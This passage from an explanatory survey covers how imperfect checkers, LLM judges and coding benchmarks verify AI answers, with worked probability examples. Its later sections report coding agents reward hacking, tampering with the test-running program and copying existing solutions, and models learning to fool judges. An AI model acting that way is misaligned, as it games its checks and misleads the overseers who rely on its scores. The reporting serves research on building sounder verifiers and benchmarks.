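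People may be able to use some of the ideas before they fully understand them. On 29 November, nine days after the proof appeared, Axiom announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but assumes three additional axioms. These are meant to express known theorems, but someone still has to confirm that they do.

Explanations for human readers are also appearing. Alpöge later said that his remark about a written version of more than 250,000 pages was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's 265-page working draft, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions but does not fully prove any of them. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the central argument, which draws on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein.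 The kernels have checked the theorem but not her prose, so mathematicians will have to check the note by reading it.

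## Answers judged by an unreliable checker

Most answers people need can't be checked with a proof kernel, certificate or exact test. Programmers run a few tests on new code, teachers mark essays, and AI companies often use one language model to judge what another has written. Such checkers pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones, so a pass only makes it more likely that an answer is right, by an amount that depends on both the answers and the checker.

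### What a pass is worth

Suppose 1% of the answers a system produces are right, and a checker passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are right, and 95 of those pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of those pass. So 95 of the 590 accepted answers, or about 16%, are right.

In general, let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $s$ the chance that a right answer passes, and $f$ the chance that a wrong one does. An answer is right and passes with probability $ps$, and is wrong and passes with probability $(1-p)f$. Therefore

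$$\Pr[\text{right, given that it passed}] = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

The table gives this chance for a checker that passes 95% of right answers.

| Share of answers that are right | $f$ = 5% | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

A checker that is reliable on easy questions can be nearly useless on hard ones. *NOVA* (2026) applies this to AI systems that search for new discoveries. As valid new findings become rarer, the share of candidates that are valid, $p$, falls, and even a small false-acceptance rate $f$ can mean that most of what the system accepts is invalid.

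The rate $f$ resembles the soundness error of an interactive proof, but it gives a much weaker guarantee because it is only an average over the wrong answers that a particular system produces, so it may rise when the system changes.

A stricter checker can help even if it rejects many right answers. If the checker in the example passed half of the right answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones, 83% of accepted answers would be right instead of 16%, but only one answer in 167 would pass instead of one in 17. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) recommends this tradeoff for systems that produce many candidates, because they can tolerate losing some right answers.

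### Trying again until something passes

Someone with an exact checker can keep guessing until an answer passes, and that answer is certain to be right. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that selecting answers with an approximate judge raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

In the example, an answer that we find by trying until one passes is right 16% of the time, however many tries it took. If the tries are independent, earlier failures have no effect on the next answer, so the first one to pass is just a typical accepted answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of tries. If $a = ps + (1-p)f$ is the chance that one answer passes, and we submit a random accepted answer out of $N$, then

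$$\Pr[\text{we submit a right answer}] = \frac{ps}{a}\left(1 - (1-a)^N\right).$$

The chance that the chosen answer is right is about 1% with one try, 7% with ten and 16% with 100, and further tries add almost nothing. There is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 answers is right, but the checker can't reliably pick it out. Iyengar reports a similar difference for a small Llama model on 128 competition maths problems. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one right answer for 98% of them, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

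*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early statement of this limit. Stroebl and colleagues tested whether a weak, cheap model could match a strong one, as many people hoped, by writing many programs and keeping one that passed the tests. They used the tasks and original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, then ran much larger sets of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were correct.

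The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs failed the hidden tests. For some models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than the first attempts of GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no number of tries would have let them match GPT-4o's accuracy. One faulty program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

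Iyengar later measured $f$ itself on HumanEval and found that it rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a strong model also makes far fewer mistakes, which can outweigh the larger share that the tests miss. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with $f$ = 1.5%, a strong one is right 90% of the time with $f$ = 31%, and the tests pass every correct program. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

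Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted programs were more likely to be wrong when the model had needed more tries. The number of tries makes no difference only for a single task, or for tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and the model gets 50% of its answers to them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 1% right. With the checker from the first example, an answer that passes on the first try is right 87% of the time, because it probably belongs to an easy task. An answer that passes only on the tenth try is right 18% of the time, because nearly all the easy tasks have had an answer pass by then.

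*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-examined answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and the share that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. Language models asked to do the same job underestimated how many were wrong.

So it can be better to stop early, even ignoring the computation each try takes. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best limit was at most five tries for all four models they compared. If wrong programs do enough harm, it is best not to try at all.

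To use any of these formulas, someone has to measure $p$, $s$ and $f$ on tasks with known answers. A small trial can be enough. In Iyengar's experiments with a simulated checker, 32 attempts at each task predicted success rates for up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. Extending the early trend with a standard growth curve gave an error of 7.6 points, because the curve kept rising after the actual success rate had levelled off.

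### Judges that make the same mistakes

Another way to improve an unreliable check is to ask a second judge. Suppose two judges each have the error rates from the first example, and we accept an answer only if both pass it. If their mistakes are independent, right answers pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 0.25% of the time. An accepted answer is then right 78% of the time. But if the second judge always agrees with the first, accepted answers are still right only 16% of the time.

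Repeating Freivalds' test for matrix products makes errors as rare as we like, because each round uses new random numbers. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a trained judge has no such guarantee, so getting the same verdict from it many times isn't evidence that it is reliable.

Iyengar examined how eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. On average, each judge accepted about 51% of the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, compared with the 15% or so that would have passed if the judges had erred independently at that rate.

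Majority voting makes the judges' more common verdict on an answer more likely to be the final one. On MATH-500, going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so an accepted answer became slightly less likely to be right. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a majority of nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones. The share of tasks with a right final answer rose by up to 4.8 percentage points.

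Shared mistakes are a particular problem when the same model produces an answer and judges it. A model that gets a question wrong because it relies on a false theorem will probably accept the theorem again when it checks the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that strong reasoning models gained little from checking their own solutions, and recommended judges that "think differently" from the solver. A judge from another company may still share many of the solver's errors if the two models were trained on similar material.

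### Do models judge better than they answer?

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces right answers and how well it recognises them. No one has proved that language models must have this gap, so researchers have to measure it.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, and most of the problems ask for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 200 of the solutions step by step. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake or lacked enough justification. They judged 58% of the 1,860 steps correct.

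Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On most problems, it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Accepting every step would give a model no advantage, because the two shares would then be equal. To score higher as a judge, it had to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones. But when most steps in a solution were incorrect, it could do this by rejecting every step.

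Despite this gap, not every model is a good judge. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges, and the weaker ones accepted almost every step. One judge, for example, accepted a claim about all inputs that the solution had proved for only one input. Models that were better at solving hard problems tended to be better judges, so judging such proofs may require a fair amount of skill at writing them.

Stronger models' errors were also harder to catch. All three judges found mistakes most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the most mistakes in Gemini's work, so GPT-5 was better than Gemini at catching its own. *Variation in Verification* (2025) likewise concludes that how easily a judge detects errors depends on the strength of the model that made them.

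Giving models more time to think helped more than having them judge repeatedly. For the open model gpt-oss-20B, more thinking time raised its score, which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100. Taking a majority of up to 16 quick judgements made hardly any difference. The models are all from 2025, so the scores may be out of date, but the experiment shows that a gap can exist on problems where exact checking isn't available.

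Improving the answers may also narrow the gap. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer maths questions in turn, each given the earlier answers. Training used the last answer as the reference, although nobody had checked it, and changed a model less when its own answer already pointed to that reference. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on average across three sets of problems, and the average gap shrank by 26 to 40%. Further rounds of training brought smaller and smaller improvements.

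### Recognising a fact

Naming the capital of France doesn't require a long search through candidates, so the reasons for thinking that proofs are harder to find than to check don't apply. Models can still recognise facts they can't recall, much as people can recognise a name on a list.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this happens by inventing 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten sentences about each fact and tested them throughout training. A model might have to name the cure, confirm that Hoibalbali is the cure, or reject a different one. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old ones much faster than the ability to recognise them.

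The two scores are hard to compare because random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost never names an obscure cure. Davidson and colleagues therefore define a corrected score that gives no credit for always choosing the more common verdict. The difficulty of judging also depends on how plausible the wrong candidates are. For example, "banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is.

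GPT 5.4 and models from the Gemini 3 family showed a similar pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024, including share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For obscure events, they could neither recall nor recognise the answer. When somewhat more had been written about an event, they could recognise the answer but not recall it, and when even more had been written, they could do both. The researchers couldn't control or inspect the training data, so this part of the study is weaker evidence about the cause.

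When Davidson and colleagues updated a fact by rewriting the training sentences with a new answer, the models learned to produce the new answer instead of the old one. But when asked about each answer separately, they accepted both. They had become better at giving the current answer than at recognising that the old one was out of date, which reverses the usual gap.

The gap can also be absent or reversed without any updating. Davidson and colleagues cite a result showing no gap on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. They also cite West and colleagues, who found cases in which models produced better answers than their judgements would suggest. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that checking helped less with factual recall than with logic or mathematics. So the size and even the direction of the gap depend on the task, the model's training and the wrong answers it has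 to reject.

### Verifier's law

Checkers matter even more when developers use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In 2025, Wei proposed "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the ease of verifying the results, and AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

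He lists five conditions that make training easier:

- People agree on what counts as a good answer.
- A check takes only seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The score closely follows the real quality of the answer.
- The score can rank answers by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so every small improvement gets a better score. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests candidates, has made progress on such problems.

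Factoring a 600-digit number satisfies the first four conditions but not the fifth, since a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. Wei notes that averaging passes and failures over many examples produces a graded score, but this helps only if some attempts succeed, and none would on numbers of this size. The law therefore depends heavily on its condition that the task be solvable, and a quick check alone doesn't guarantee that training will get started.

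People can sometimes make checking easier by doing some work beforehand. An answer key lets a program mark answers to a hard maths problem, and a good set of tests lets it check code. *RLVE* (2025) describes training puzzles that use this approach. To make a sudoku, a program removes some numbers from a completed grid. It can then check any solution against the rules without being able to solve the puzzle itself.

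Wei's main evidence is that most popular tests of AI have been easy to mark, and that AI has so far solved them. This is suggestive, but he also says that tests without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so we have few widely used hard-to-mark tests for comparison. The law seems more plausible as a claim about how fast training can go than as a prediction about which problems have solutions that AI can find.

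### Training finds the checker's faults

The fourth condition, that the score follows real quality, is hard to maintain during training. In the first example, 590 of 10,000 answers passed, and 495 of those were wrong. If we train a model to imitate the accepted answers perfectly, its pass rate rises from 6% to 100%, but only 16% of its answers are right.

Selecting again with the same checker wouldn't help, because a fixed set of tests accepts the same wrong programs every time. It could even make the results worse if some kind of wrong answer passes the tests and is easier to produce than a right one. Researchers call this reward hacking.

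*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that the unreliability of checkers is a basic difficulty rather than a series of separate bugs. A checker can only approximate what people want, and people often can't fully describe what they want until they see an answer that gets it wrong. The team concludes that, for current AI systems, reliably checking complicated code is now harder than producing it.

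The paper compares checkers by whether they can mark enough attempts for training, reflect what people really want, and keep working against a model that is learning to exploit them. Tests can mark enough attempts and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what makes software good. Language-model judges can also mark enough attempts and can consider much more than tests do, but stronger models learn to fool them. Human experts judge quality well and are hard to fool, but they can't mark millions of attempts.

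The team studied how its agents behaved on real programming tasks with automatic tests. In about 8% of runs, an agent tampered with the program that ran the tests. Of these runs, 41% passed, compared with 60% overall. In about 4% of runs, an agent retrieved an existing solution instead of writing one, and 72% of those runs passed. Training based only on test results would therefore tend to encourage copying.

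To prevent this, the team removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests and monitored how the agents reached their solutions. Across three sets of coding tasks, illegitimate passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while legitimate passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61% even though the agents solved many more tasks legitimately. The developer made these measurements itself, and they can include only the shortcuts that a person or program recognised.

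The Qwen Team keeps improving the checker as the model improves. For example, judges that only read a website's source code tended to reward longer code, so the team used a judge that opened the page in a browser and tried it out. This is practical, but it loses the main advantage of a fixed checker, which is that people can work out once how far to trust it. An exact proof checker avoids most of this problem, although a model could still exploit a faulty formal statement.

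### When the tests themselves are wrong

Coding tests also measure how good models are, and faults in the tests can make the measurements misleading. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on real bugs and feature requests. In each task, a model has to change a program so that it passes tests taken from the original project. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after trying to remove faulty tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped relying on it.

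The audit covered the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. According to OpenAI, at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that wrote correct code every time might therefore have scored only about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. When scores are this close to the limit, slow progress may reflect the tests more than the models.

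OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training, which makes the faulty tests a bigger problem. For example, if a test requires a function name that the task description never mentions, a model that remembers the original solution can pass where a better programmer would fail, so a higher score could partly reflect memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a similar audit had found faults in about 30% of the tasks. If that share applies to the public tasks, a model that passed every sound task would still have needed to pass about a third of the faulty ones to reach 80.3%. Some faulty tests may accept incomplete work, and others may require details that a model can guess or remember.

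These faults are easy to miss because an unsolved task looks the same whether it is difficult or impossible. The Qwen Team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely than others to have unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. Training on faulty tasks wastes attempts and may penalize correct work.

One safeguard is to keep a second set of tests away from the model and the people who select its answers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by coding agents on long tasks as the difference between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Stroebl and colleagues took the same precaution. If they had used the original HumanEval tests both to choose and to grade programs, every accepted program would have counted as correct.
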